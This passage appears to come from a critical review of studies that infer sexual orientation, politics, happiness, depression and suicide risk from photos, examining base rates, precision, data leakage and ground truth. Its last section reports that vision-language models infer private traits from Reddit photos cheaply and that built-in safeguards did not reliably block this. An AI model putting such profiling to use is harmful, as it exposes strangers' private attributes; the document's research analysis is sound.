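Kosinski and Wang are right that the privacy threat exists whatever the cause, and the critics accept that the concern is real. But the cause affects who can carry out the threat. If the predictions rely mostly on make-up, glasses and camera angles, a government with standard ID photos would learn much less than someone scrolling through selfies.

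### Political orientation, with and without the pose

Kosinski's 2021 study used the same approach on a much larger scale, with profile photos of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. The software correctly picked out the conservative in 72% of liberal–conservative pairs, compared with about 55% for human judges doing similar tasks. When both people in a pair had the same age, gender and ethnicity, it was still right 69% of the time.

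Kosinski also tested some of the features that a critic might say explain his result. Head orientation alone gave 58% accuracy and emotional expression 57%. Head pose, expression, glasses and facial hair together gave only 59%, far below the full software's accuracy. He concedes, though, that better measurements of such passing features might account for the whole result. In an interview with Simmons (2021), he went further, saying that facial images contain many non-biological factors, such as self-presentation and image quality. His critics had said something similar about the earlier study.

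The 72% accuracy comes from an easier task than real profiling. Kosinski left out about half of the dating-site users, who had called themselves centrist, libertarian, green or something else, or said they didn't know. Software that sorts everyone into two groups would label those people too.

For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2023), Kosinski and colleagues photographed 591 people in a laboratory, controlling for expression, head position and self-presentation. After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated with people's political scores at 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At that strength, the software would correctly rank two randomly chosen people by political score about 57% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. Human raters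 did almost as well, at 0.21. On photos of 3,401 politicians, the software's correlation was about 0.13.

Faces seem to carry a little information about politics even without the pose and styling, but the software no longer had its big advantage over people. The most likely reason is that much of that advantage came from how people photograph themselves, though the two studies differ in enough ways that this isn't certain.

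### When a correct label does harm

Kosinski and Wang consider how their classifier would perform on 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay and 53 straight, which gives 67% recall, 94% specificity and 47% precision.

In a country that punishes homosexuality, all 100 men the software labelled gay are in danger. The 53 it labelled wrongly may face suspicion over something untrue, and the 47 it exposed may have told nobody they are gay. A more accurate classifier would mislabel fewer men but expose more gay men. A perfect one would expose all 70 gay men and mislabel nobody, which would be the worst result for those 70.

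Errors can also expose people. If a trans man's profile lists him as a man but the software labels his face "female", someone who sees both could guess that he is trans.

Kosinski says that he published to warn people, after finding startups that already offered such services, and that he doesn't build tools for predicting intimate traits. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because although he used existing face-recognition software, he trained the final step that turned its output into "liberal" or "conservative". Peng, Chi and Luo similarly retrained the last layer of Inception v3 to find pets. Anyone with labelled photos can easily train such a step.

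Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that software should let people correct the gender it assigns them, just as someone misgendered by another person can object and receive an apology. This could work in an app that shows users what it has inferred, but it could not have worked in the pet studies, whose users never saw their labels. Biscuit's owner could correct the label "woman" only by telling a company something they have chosen to keep off Instagram.

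## Emotions: what a smile score measures

Software is much better at finding smiles than at guessing politics or sexual orientation, because a smile is visible in the picture. The detector in *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, agreed with human raters on 90.8% of 10,721 test images, and its accuracy hardly varied with gender, age or skin tone. If a detector like this finds a smile in a selfie of Biscuit's owner, the owner is probably smiling. The pet studies went further and treated a user's average smile score as their happiness.

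### Four things a smile could stand for

People use "happy" for several different things, and a smile is closer to some of them than to others.

| | What it is | How long it lasts | What has to be true to infer it from a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Movement of the facial muscles | Seconds | The detector works |
| Emotion | A feeling about something, such as delight at a joke | Seconds or minutes | The person smiled because they felt happy |
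| Mood | A background feeling that need not be about anything | Hours or days | The photographed moment was typical of that day |
| Wellbeing | How satisfied someone is with their life, and how often they feel good or bad | Months or years | The photos are typical of the person's life, and they smile about as readily as other people who are equally happy |

A smile detector measures only facial expression, and does so indirectly. A Face++ score reflects the software's confidence that a person is smiling, so a score of 90 does not mean that someone is 50% happier than a person who scores 60.

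Neither pet study spells out the argument for moving from expression to wellbeing, but it needs three premises:

1. People smile when they feel happy and mostly don't when they don't.
2. The smiles people post are typical of their daily lives.
3. A person's average over many photos tracks their wellbeing.

### Do smiles go with feeling happy?

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on whether particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. They concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for others to infer the emotion from the face. They also noted that most studies don't report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. Without that number, someone using a smile detector to find happy people can't tell how many of the smiles are false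 alarms.

The best estimates of the link between emotions and facial expressions come from pooling many experiments. An early version of one such analysis, cited by Barrett and colleagues, covered 47 studies and 3,599 people, and found that people made the predicted face in about 19% of emotional episodes on average. The later version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), found an average correlation of 0.30 between the strength of an emotion and the strength of the matching expression. With a correlation of 0.30 and normally distributed scores, the person who feels an emotion more strongly than another also shows it more strongly about 60% of the time. These averages cover six emotions, including fear and disgust, so the figure for happiness alone may differ.

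A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argued that the same numbers show a robust link. The effect is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and the original analysis left studies of amusement out of its main figures for happiness. The omission matters because *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found a strong link between smiling and amusement but only a weak to moderate one between smiling and other positive emotions. A smile is therefore better evidence that someone found something funny than that they are content.

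I don't think the two sides disagree much about the facts. A correlation of 0.30 is large for social psychology but far too weak for judging one person from one face.

Another problem with photos is that people smile at other people, and someone taking a selfie for Instagram has an audience in mind. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies in which researchers looked for "Duchenne" smiles in judo fighters who had just won their matches. These smiles involve the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth, and many psychologists have treated them as the mark of real enjoyment. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

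The faces of people acting out an emotion also match its textbook expression better than the faces of people who are feeling it, so a posed happy face can look happier than a happy person's. Even professional actors vary a lot in how they portray emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate consistency, one of which was happiness.

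Better software could use more of the face than the mouth. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But the videos showed moving faces reacting to something, so the findings may not apply to an Instagram selfie, which is a single frame that its owner chose.

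A vision-language model could also use the caption, the birthday cake and the other people in the picture. This should improve its guess about the occasion, and it may improve its guess about the feeling. Testers can't tell whether it does by comparing the model's answers with the opinions of human viewers, because that only measures agreement, as with gender labels. Barrett and colleagues complain that researchers often call this agreement accuracy.

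### Do posted smiles represent daily life?

People choose which moments to photograph, arrange their faces for the camera, and choose which photos to post on Instagram, and each of these choices favours good moments. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Instagram users tend to post positive images, but they don't correct for it.

In the Google study, Poh and colleagues recorded 233 American adults for a week through the front cameras of their phones, in eight-second clips that started automatically after the phone was unlocked. The participants had agreed to be recorded for general research and did not know that anyone would analyse their smiles. Smiles were rare in the clips, but most faces on social media are smiling, according to Mitchell in *Aggregating Information Based on Geolocated Twitter Data*, a student review of research that uses Twitter posts.

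Participants in the Google study also provided far more material. They uploaded about 230 clips a day, or roughly half an hour of video, while Biscuit's owner posted about twenty selfies in a year.

Suppose someone is happy in half of the photos taken of them, and smiles in 90% of those photos and 70% of the others, because people usually smile for photos. Seeing a smile then raises the chance that they were happy from 50% to only 56%, while seeing no smile lowers it to 25%. These invented numbers show why a smile is weak evidence of happiness when smiling is the default, and why a missing smile can be more informative.

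The default expression in photos also changes over time. *Does smile intensity in photographs really predict longevity?* (Dufner, Brümmer and colleagues, 2018) retested a 2010 finding that baseball players with a full smile in their photos were half as likely to die in any given year as those who didn't smile. The result did not replicate in nearly the same group of players or in 527 others. In the full database of players, higher smile scores from software predicted a longer life, but the effect vanished once the analysis accounted for birth year. Earlier players rarely smiled in photos and also died younger.

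The software measured smiles correctly, since its scores correlated at 0.70 or more with the judgements of trained human coders. But the smiles reflected the customs of the time.

### Does a person's average track their wellbeing?

Averaging smile scores over many photos roughly cancels out random errors, such as a blink in one picture or a laugh at a passing dog in another. A habit of always or never grinning at cameras still affects the average because it appears in every photo.

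Wu and colleagues justified their score by citing *Collective smile*, in which Abdullah, Murnane and colleagues (2015) detected smiles in 9 million geolocated tweets from a 16-month period. They checked the resulting "Smile Index" against the wording of tweets and self-reported happiness. According to Mitchell, the index rose at weekends, on holidays and during celebrations, and fell during disasters. This is evidence that smiles track the mood of large populations over time, but the pet studies scored individual users.

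The formula was different as well. Mitchell explains that the Smile Index divides the number of photos with a smile by the number of all photos, including those without faces, to correct for the fact that most faces online are smiling. When Hurricane Sandy hit the United States in 2012, people posted more photos without faces, and the index fell. The pet studies divided only by the number of photos with faces, so if Biscuit's owner had a miserable autumn and posted only pictures of the dog, their happiness score would not change.

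The Google study has the same strength and limit. Its smile scores were lowest on Monday and peaked on Sunday, and they correlated at 0.92 with happiness in a national Gallup poll. That correlation is based on seven points, one for each day of the week. Poh and colleagues first subtracted each person's own average, so it compares people's Sundays with their Mondays, not one person with another. They also found large differences in how much people usually smile, but they didn't ask the participants how happy they were, so the study can't show whether the frequent smilers were happier.

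Direct tests on individuals have had conflicting results. A University of Virginia thesis, *What A "Facebook Smile" Reveals About Future Happiness*, scored the smiles in single Facebook profile photos from students' first semester. Stronger smiles predicted higher life satisfaction three and a half years later, even after adjusting for personality and initial life satisfaction. This is the best evidence for reading wellbeing from social-media photos, but the samples were small. The second study had only 36 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Facebook Profile Pics Predict Future Happiness*.

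*Expressions of positive emotion in photographs* (Freese, Meland and Irwin, 2006) used a much larger sample, comparing the high-school yearbook photos of 3,007 people from Wisconsin with surveys taken decades later. Smiles predicted almost nothing in the surveys. On a depression questionnaire where higher scores mean more symptoms, women in their fifties averaged 9.3 if they had Duchenne smiles in their photos, 9.4 if they had other smiles and 9.7 if they didn't smile. The men's averages were also nearly identical. The few links, such as feeling close to one's spouse, mostly faded in a later survey.

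Freese and colleagues then checked yearbooks from the year before to see whether the smiles were consistent. Of the students who smiled in 1957, 78% had also smiled in 1956, compared with 39% of those who didn't smile in 1957, so whether a person smiles for a photo is fairly stable. The supposedly genuine Duchenne smile was not consistent between the two years. Among students who smiled in both, 15 of the 36 with a Duchenne smile in 1957 also had one in 1956, compared with 11 of the 19 without one in 1957.

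A hundred Instagram posts should be more informative than a single formal portrait, such as a 1957 yearbook photo, but mostly about how readily the person smiles at cameras.

### The gaps between women and men and between races

In the later pet study, women scored about 11.5 points higher than men on smiles but no higher on captions, which may only mean that they smile more for cameras. In the Google study, women also smiled more in the unposed phone clips, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to posed photos. The detector was equally accurate for both sexes, so it probably didn't create the gap. Women could still be happier, but a lifelong habit of smiling more would explain both results.

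This also offers a more mundane explanation for the claim by Wu and colleagues that men are more sensitive to pets. They themselves suggested that women's higher scores left less room for a pet to make a difference. If women already smile in most of their photos, their score can't rise much even if a pet makes them happier.

The racial gap is harder to dismiss because it appears in both smiles and captions. Peng, Chi and Luo found that users whom Face++ labelled Asian scored slightly lower than white users on both, though the caption gap was at most 0.025 on a scale from -1 to 1. The caption program relies on a dictionary of English words, so it would score a cheerful caption in Korean as neutral. Mitchell notes that East Asians tend to show less intense expressions in photographs. Different photo customs and some non-English captions could therefore produce both gaps without any difference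 in happiness.

Mitchell reports that Abdullah and colleagues responded to the cultural problem by arguing that the index still works because *changes* in the share of smiling photos are similar across cultures. That is a fair defence of tracking one country over time, but it doesn't justify ranking one group above another. Peng, Chi and Luo nevertheless planned to collect posts from the Chinese platforms WeChat and Weibo to analyse happiness by culture.

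### When a weak proxy is good enough

A simple model shows when a smile score can be useful:

smile score = (a × happiness) + smiling habit + random error

Here *a* is how strongly happiness shows in a person's photos, and "smiling habit" covers everything that makes people smile more or less at the same level of happiness, including gender norms, culture and the kind of account they run. In a large group, the random errors average out. The gap between two groups is then:

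gap in scores = (a × gap in happiness) + gap in smiling habits

If the two groups have the same habits on average, the second term is zero and even a weak proxy will show which group is happier, provided that *a* is positive and the same for both. Comparing the same people on Sundays and Mondays comes close to this. Comparing pet owners and non-owners from one random pool might too, though dog owners may take more photos in company, where people tend to smile more. Comparing #mydog with #selfies fails because the hashtags select for different habits.

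When a tool scores one person, there is no second group to cancel out the effect of smiling habits. If the gap between women's and men's scores came entirely from habit, a tool that flagged everyone scoring below 40 as unhappy would flag a man who scored 38 but not an equally happy woman, who would score about 50.

Comparing people with their own past scores avoids this error and is the best version of the idea. But it still assumes that a person's smiling habits stay fixed, and habits change for reasons unrelated to mood. Biscuit's owner could drop from 80 in the spring to 45 in the autumn because they got braces.

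## Depression and suicide risk predicted from photos

Peng, Chi and Luo suggested that smile scores could one day warn of depression, but they couldn't test the idea because they didn't know which of their users were depressed. For *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, Reece and Danforth (2017) recruited 71 people with a history of depression and 95 without one, and compared the two groups' photos. Their most widely reported claim was that software had outperformed family doctors.

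### How the study worked

Both groups came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants logged in to Instagram through an app and agreed to share everything they had posted. Of the people who began the survey, 43% refused to do this. The study collected 43,950 photos from 166 users.

People in the depressed group reported a clinical diagnosis and its approximate date. They also had to score at least 22 on the CES-D, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The study was first published with a mistake in this rule, which excluded people who scored 22 or higher. An erratum in September 2017 corrected the rule to exclude scores of 21 or lower, and the results did not change.

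People in the healthy group only had to use Instagram actively and report no history of depression. The study's supplement doesn't mention a symptom questionnaire for them, so someone with undiagnosed depression could have counted as healthy.

For each photo, software recorded:

- the average hue, saturation (how vivid the colours are) and brightness of its pixels
- whether the user had applied an Instagram filter
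- whether it showed any faces, and how many
- how many likes and comments it received.

The researchers then combined everything a user had posted on one day into a "user-day" and added the number of posts. This produced 24,713 user-days, averaging fewer than two photos each. They used these to train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a user-day using a series of yes/no tests, such as whether its brightness exceeds some value, and the forest combines the trees' results.

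They built two models. The all-data model used every post. The pre-diagnosis model used only what the depressed participants had posted before their first diagnosis, because people who know they have depression may choose photos that express it.

### Bluer, greyer and darker, but only slightly

The depressed users' photos were bluer, greyer and darker on average, and received more comments but fewer likes. They were more likely to include a face but had fewer faces per photo, which might mean that depressed people socialise in smaller groups. Depressed users applied filters less often. When they did, they disproportionately chose Inkwell, which turns a photo black and white, while healthy users favoured Valencia, which lightens it.

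The differences behind these findings were small, which is easy to overlook because they fit the popular image of depression so well. In the study's 2016 preprint, brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.535 on depressed users' days and 0.547 on healthy users' days, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in each group. If brightness is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen day from the depressed group would be darker than one from the healthy group about 52% of the time.

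The evidence that the photos were greyer is weaker still. Before diagnosis, the depressed users' photos were slightly more vivid, with an average saturation of 0.348, against 0.347 for the healthy users. They were greyer only after the statistical model adjusted for the other features. The face counts were also unreliable, because the detector was accurate for only about 60% of the photos in which it reported a face.

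Other Mechanical Turk workers, who knew nothing about the users, rated 13,184 of the photos for happiness and sadness on a scale from 0 to 5. The depressed users' photos averaged 2.30 for happiness, and the healthy users' photos averaged 2.51. Relative to the spread of scores, that gap is more than twice as large as the one in brightness. But the ratings were almost unrelated to colour, so photos that people rated as sad were not noticeably bluer or darker than the rest.

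Something other than depression could also explain the differences:

- **Gender.** About 65% of the healthy group were women, but the researchers did not record gender in the depressed group. If the groups differed, some of the "markers of depression" could be differences between men's and women's photos.
- **Time.** Posts from before a diagnosis are older, on average, than a healthy user's full history up to 2016. The depressed users' photos averaged 12.7 likes before diagnosis and 16.2 over their whole history, as might happen if their audiences grew over time.
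- **A few heavy posters.** Depressed users posted 349 photos on average, but the median was 196, so some people contributed far more than others. The regression behind the reported markers treated 24,713 days as separate pieces of evidence, although they came from only 166 people.

### The comparison with doctors

Fortune (2017) reported that the tool could identify depression in 70% of the study's participants, more effectively than doctors. IBTimes UK's *Researchers develop AI that can tell if you're depressed* added that the doctors had analysed the same Instagram photos, but no doctor looked at any of them. Reece and Danforth took the doctors' figures from an earlier review of 118 studies, in which general practitioners had assessed 50,371 patients without using questionnaires. Their assessments were checked against those of psychiatrists or structured interviews, and 21.9% of the patients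 were depressed.

The first three rows of this table are the published results. The other three follow from those results and the share of depressed user-days in the data.

| | General practitioners | All-data model | Pre-diagnosis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.510 | 0.697 | 0.318 |
| Specificity | 0.813 | 0.478 | 0.833 |
| Precision | 0.42 | 0.604 | 0.541 |
| Base rate in the data | about 21% | 53% | 38% |
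| Precision if the base rate were 21% | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Precision if the base rate were 8% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The researchers wrote that their model showed "considerable improvement" over general practitioners, and pointed out that most of its depression labels were correct, while most of the doctors' were not. But precision, the share of depression labels that are correct, depends on the base rate of depression in the data. More than half of the user-days in the all-data set came from depressed people, so a program that labelled every day "depressed" would have had a precision of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the all-data model.

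The doctors had a much harder job, because only about a fifth of their patients were depressed. The table's base rate of 21% is calculated from the doctors' recall, specificity and precision, and is close to the review's 21.9%. At that base rate, both models would have lower precision than the doctors' 0.42. In a group in which 53% are depressed, the doctors' precision would be 0.76.

The all-data model has higher recall than the doctors because it flags people very freely. It wrongly flags 52% of healthy user-days, while doctors wrongly diagnose 19% of healthy patients. The average of recall and specificity, which is 50% for random guessing, is 66% for the doctors, 59% for the all-data model and 58% for the pre-diagnosis model.

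The paper also reports F1, a score that combines recall and precision. The all-data model scored 0.647 and the doctors 0.461, but labelling every day "depressed" would have scored 0.696.

General practitioners correctly cleared 81% of healthy patients, but more than half of the people they diagnosed with depression were healthy, because healthy patients were so much more common. One sentence in the paper confuses these two measures, claiming that the practitioners were more likely than not to misdiagnose healthy people as depressed.

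Reece and Danforth call the comparison informal and describe their findings as promising leads rather than enduring facts. They also suggest that the method could become a blueprint for mental health screening.

### Screening a million people

If a service ran the all-data model on one million users, 8% of whom were depressed, and the published rates applied to people, the model would flag 55,760 of the 80,000 depressed users and 480,240 of the 920,000 others. About 10% of the 536,000 people flagged would be depressed. The model would miss about 24,000 depressed people.

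If the service had picked 536,000 users at random, 8% of them would have been depressed. A flag therefore raises the chance that someone is depressed from 8% to 10%.

The pre-diagnosis model would flag far fewer people, about 179,000, of whom 14% would be depressed. But it would miss nearly 55,000 of the 80,000 depressed users.

Photo screening adds little when the next step is a short questionnaire. Some screening programmes can accept low precision because the follow-up is easy and harmless, but a service that would have to send the questionnaire to more than half of its users might as well send it to all of them. The study's ground truth was also based partly on a questionnaire, the CES-D, so anyone who can ask people about their symptoms can skip the photos. Photo screening is mainly useful to someone who can't ask or would rather not.

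### Why a user-day is not a person

The screening example treats results about days as results about people, as many readers of the study have done. Fortune reported a figure of 70% of "participants," but it was 70% of the days on which depressed participants posted. The 2025 review *Social Media for Mental Health* similarly describes the study as sorting users into healthy and depressed groups. The researchers contributed to the confusion by sometimes writing "participants" when they meant user-days, which they acknowledge in a footnote they did for clarity.

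Labelling a person requires a rule for combining the results from different days, and the choice of rule can change the outcome greatly. If users have each posted on 100 days and the model's errors on different days are unrelated, a rule that labels anyone with more than 50 flagged days as depressed catches nearly every depressed user but also mislabels about 63% of healthy ones. Requiring more than 60 flagged days catches about 98% of depressed users and mislabels only about 5% of healthy ones.

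The second result is unrealistically good because one person's photos tend to produce the same error repeatedly, like the furry cushion misread as a pet. Accuracy for people could therefore be better or worse than accuracy for days, and the study doesn't report it.

Reece and Danforth also labeled each day by the user's diagnosis. In the all-data model, if someone was diagnosed in 2015, every day they had ever posted on counted as depressed, including the day of a birthday party in 2012. Reece and Danforth acknowledge that depression doesn't persist at every moment, and they chose user-days partly for that reason, but splitting a person's history into days doesn't show on which days the person was depressed.

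### The same people in training and testing

The researchers trained their classifiers on a random 70% of the user-days and tested them on the other 30%. They don't describe any step to keep each person's days in the same set. For someone with 20 user-days, the chance of all of them landing in one set is less than 0.1%, so almost every participant must have appeared in both.

When the same user's days appear in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's habits. Suppose one depressed user usually gets about 90 likes, rarely shows a face and always uses the Inkwell filter. After training on 70 of that user's days, the classifier has a good chance of labelling the other 30 correctly even if these habits are unrelated to depression. The settings that worked best let each tree keep splitting the data until it had isolated single user-days, which makes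 this kind of memorising easier. The published figures, which were already modest, may therefore overstate how well the classifier works on people it has never seen.

For *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (2026), Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues recorded the phone screens of adults who had had suicidal thoughts or behaviours in the past month. With the participants' consent, an app took a screenshot every five seconds of phone use for 28 days. Six times a day, participants received a short survey that asked, among other things, whether they were having suicidal thoughts at that moment. The analysis covered 70 people and about 2.5 million screenshots taken in the two hours before each completed survey.

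The researchers measured performance with the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested their models in two ways:

| Test | AUC of the best image model |
|---|---|
| Train on the first 70% of each person's surveys, test on the rest | 0.83 |
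| Train on half of the people, test on the other half | about 0.50 |

The model was useful only for people in its training data. For new people, a much simpler method that searched the on-screen text for 276 crisis-related terms did better, with an AUC of 0.62.

The training half contained only about 35 people, so a larger study might generalise better. All the participants had recently been suicidal, and telling them apart is harder than picking them out of the general population. Even the 0.83 could partly reflect differences between people, since a model can score much better by learning who reports suicidal thoughts most often. Screenshots also include private messages and everything a person reads, so they contain far more than the photos someone chooses to post.

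The Instagram study used a more forgiving test than Jacobucci and colleagues did. It split its data at random, which mixes neighbouring days together, while they tested on days that came after the training period. Their model had millions of screenshots and still couldn't transfer what it had learned to new people, so there is little reason to assume that a model using colour averages and like counts could.

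### Suicide risk from Facebook photos

In *Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models*, Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by representing each person with a single row of data. They used Mechanical Turk to recruit 841 Facebook users, who shared a year of activity, including 177,220 images, and completed the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used questionnaire. Ninety-two of them (11%) met the strict cut-off for high risk, which represents severe suicidal thoughts.

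To describe the images, the researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They gave it sets of descriptions, such as "a photo of a family", "a photo of friends", "a photo of colleagues" and "a photo of a couple", and CLIP gave each one a probability, with the probabilities in a set adding up to 1. Other sets covered whether the photo was dark or bright, whether it was a selfie, and whether the person in it was happy or sad. The researchers averaged each description's score over all of a user's images and fed the 24 averages into a logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each one a weight.

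The researchers trained the formula on some users and tested it on others, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. The average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.62 for ResNet, a standard image-recognition model. At the threshold they chose, recall was 0.515, specificity 0.829 and precision 0.295, so about seven in ten of the flagged users were not at high risk.

High-risk users posted images that CLIP rated as darker, more negative and less likely to show a family. This fits psychological theories that link suicide to painful emotions and a lack of belonging. However, high-risk users' images also scored higher on "a photo of friends", which goes against the theory.

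This is better evidence than the Instagram study's. The results concern people rather than days, the training and test groups didn't overlap, and the gap in darkness was about half a standard deviation. But high-risk users were also more than four years younger on average and had 23% lower incomes, and the researchers don't report adjusting for either difference. The formula might therefore partly reflect how younger or poorer people's photos look.

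Precision would also fall sharply in a wider population. If 1% of users were at high risk, a tool with the same recall and specificity would flag about 174,000 people out of a million. Only about 3% of those flagged would be at high risk, and the tool would miss nearly half of all high-risk users. Any system that monitors a whole platform faces this problem, including the suicide-prevention systems that platforms already run.

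"Predict" is also too strong a word for what the study did. The formula used photos from the year before a questionnaire to estimate how people would answer it, and the researchers didn't follow participants afterwards to see who attempted suicide. Badian and colleagues compare their result with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58, which they describe as typical of 50 years of suicide research. Those older models had a range of targets, including attempts and deaths, which are rarer and probably harder to predict than questionnaire answers.

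### What counts as the right answer

*AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources of ground truth in this field, each of which measures something different: health records, clinical questionnaires and people's own public statements, such as "I was diagnosed with depression".

| Study | Ground truth | What a correct label would tell you |
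|---|---|---|
| Reece and Danforth | A diagnosis the person reports, plus a questionnaire on symptoms | This day's photos belong to someone who has had a diagnosis and still had symptoms when surveyed |
| Badian and colleagues | A questionnaire on suicide risk | This person reported severe suicidal thoughts |
| Jacobucci and colleagues | Repeated questions about the present moment | This person reported some suicidal thoughts at the next survey |

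Clinicians make the diagnoses in health records, but the records leave out everyone who never sought help. Reece and Danforth raise a related concern about their own sample, that people who get a diagnosis tend to be well informed and well supported. Questionnaires can reach people without a diagnosis, but they depend on honest answers. Badian and colleagues note that their participants filled in the form remotely, with no personal contact.

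Public statements of a diagnosis are the easiest data to collect, since researchers can search for them without contacting anybody. But they come only from people willing to make them, and the comparison group will contain depressed people who have kept quiet. A classifier trained on these data may learn to recognise openness about mental illness as well as the illness itself.

*Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* is a 2026 study of images that young psychiatric patients in the UK posted before and after self-harm. It took the patients' main diagnoses from health records and measured their current symptoms with questionnaires, which makes it possible to distinguish patients who are ill now from those who have mostly recovered.

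Recent technical work mostly concerns the data used to make predictions. *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media* (2025) combines the text of tweets with users' profiles, the images they post and any words in those images. *VIS-DICT* (2026) deals with the common case where some of this data is missing, for example because a user posts no pictures. Ricard, Marsch and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Utility of Community-Generated Social Media Content for Detecting Depression*, earlier tried to identify depressed Instagram users from what their friends and followers wrote in response to them, which users can't easily control. Adding more kinds of data may well improve accuracy, but it can't correct for labels that measure something other than the condition being predicted. Owen and colleagues conclude that methods based on images, voice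 and video need more development before anyone considers them for health care.

### Markers and diagnoses

A marker is a measurable feature more common among people with a condition than among those without it, while a diagnosis is a judgement that a particular person has the condition. A photo contains almost none of the information used to diagnose depression. In-Mind's *Diagnosed by AI*, an article for general readers, explains that depression involves persistent low mood, fatigue or loss of interest for at least two weeks, and that psychotherapists diagnose it with standard questionnaires and interviews, taking the person's life history into account.

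Dark photos may be a real marker of depression, since both the Instagram study and the Facebook study linked darker images to worse mental health. But they reveal very little about any one person, as the 52% figure for brightness shows, and several conditions can share the same marker. *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* compared images donated by patients with an established diagnosis with those of healthy volunteers. The patients' images were less colourful and less saturated, and they tended to be darker, though the difference in darkness wasn't significant. A classifier trained only on depressed and healthy people has no label for schizophrenia, so it would have to label a person with schizophrenia as either depressed or healthy.

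Markers may also work differently across groups. In-Mind cites research in which software analysing social-media posts detected depression less accurately in Black Americans than in white Americans. The Instagram study was too small to check for such differences.

A past diagnosis also doesn't show that someone is depressed now. Suppose someone had depression in 2019, recovered, and has always liked grey, wintry photos. If a classifier flags their account today, the flag matches their medical history but is wrong about their current state. An employer or insurer who saw only the word "depressed" couldn't tell whether it described the past or the present.

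The claim that software can spot depression before a diagnosis has a similar problem. The model behind it used posts from any time before the diagnosis, perhaps years before the person became ill, and participants recalled the diagnosis dates from memory. The survey also asked whether participants had suspected they were depressed before a doctor confirmed it. Those who had would have learned nothing new from an early flag, but it could have revealed their depression to someone else.

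## Profiling with general-purpose AI models

Reece and Danforth's classifier could look only for depression. To find a second trait, they would have needed new participants, new labels and another round of training. With a vision-language model, a user can skip these steps, upload a photo and type a question such as "What does this person do for a living?"

### One model for every trait

Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, asked three models that anyone can download whether each of 8,000 photos revealed each of 67 private details, such as age, tattoos and signatures. They did no further training and used a single graphics card. The models rarely missed a detail that human annotators had marked, but they also reported many that the annotators had not.

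Some of these cases were human oversights. The researchers rechecked 50 photos in which all three models had identified an age group but the annotator had not, and the models were right in 64% of them. For gender, they were right in only 18%, and their most common mistake was assigning a gender to a statue.

Peng, Chi and Luo tested their classifier for detecting pets on 4,500 new photos, so they knew how often it was wrong. Someone who asks a vision-language model whether a stranger is religious gets a fluent answer without an error rate, and possibly nobody has tested the model on that question.

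General-purpose models can also use everything in a picture, whereas Face++ used only the face. The main example in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* is a photo of a dormitory room, which a student might post to ask for advice on arranging the furniture. GPT-4V identified a logo on the wall as that of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and inferred that the student was in Wisconsin. Any American football fan could have made the same guess, and it could be wrong, because the Packers have fans in other states and the logo might belong to a roommate.

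### The Reddit test

The same researchers collected photos from Reddit, where most people post under pseudonyms, and gave them 554 labels covering age, sex, income, occupation, home location and three other traits. Only about a tenth of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person. GPT-4V, the best of the seven models tested, got 77.6% of all the labels right and 76.4% of the labels from pictures with nobody in them. The safeguards built into commercial models did not reliably prevent them from inferring these traits.

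GPT-4V's accuracy varied a lot by trait. It was right about sex 94.5% of the time but about income only 46.3%. It got home location right 87% of the time when only the country had to match, but 58% when the full label, often a city or state, had to match.

Labelling with GPT-4V cost $12, compared with $1,400 for 40 hours of human labelling. That is roughly two cents per label instead of $2.50, so asking a dozen questions about one person would cost about 26 cents instead of $30. At that price, a criminal could afford to profile thousands of people before choosing whom to scam.

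These results are from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger models. The 77.6% also covers only questions that a patient person could answer from the picture. The researchers made the labels themselves by studying each photo, with web searches where necessary. They recorded only what they could reliably work out, then dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted. For a random Reddit photo, many of the same questions would have no answer in the image, and a model that guessed anyway would often be wrong.

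### Ten photos and twelve traits

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, profiled people from sets of their photos rather than single images. They recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, each of whom supplied ten photos and the true answers for 12 attributes, including age, income, health, hygiene habits, leadership tendency and personality type. Their system, HolmesEye, used one AI model to describe and compare the photos and another to combine the descriptions into a profile.

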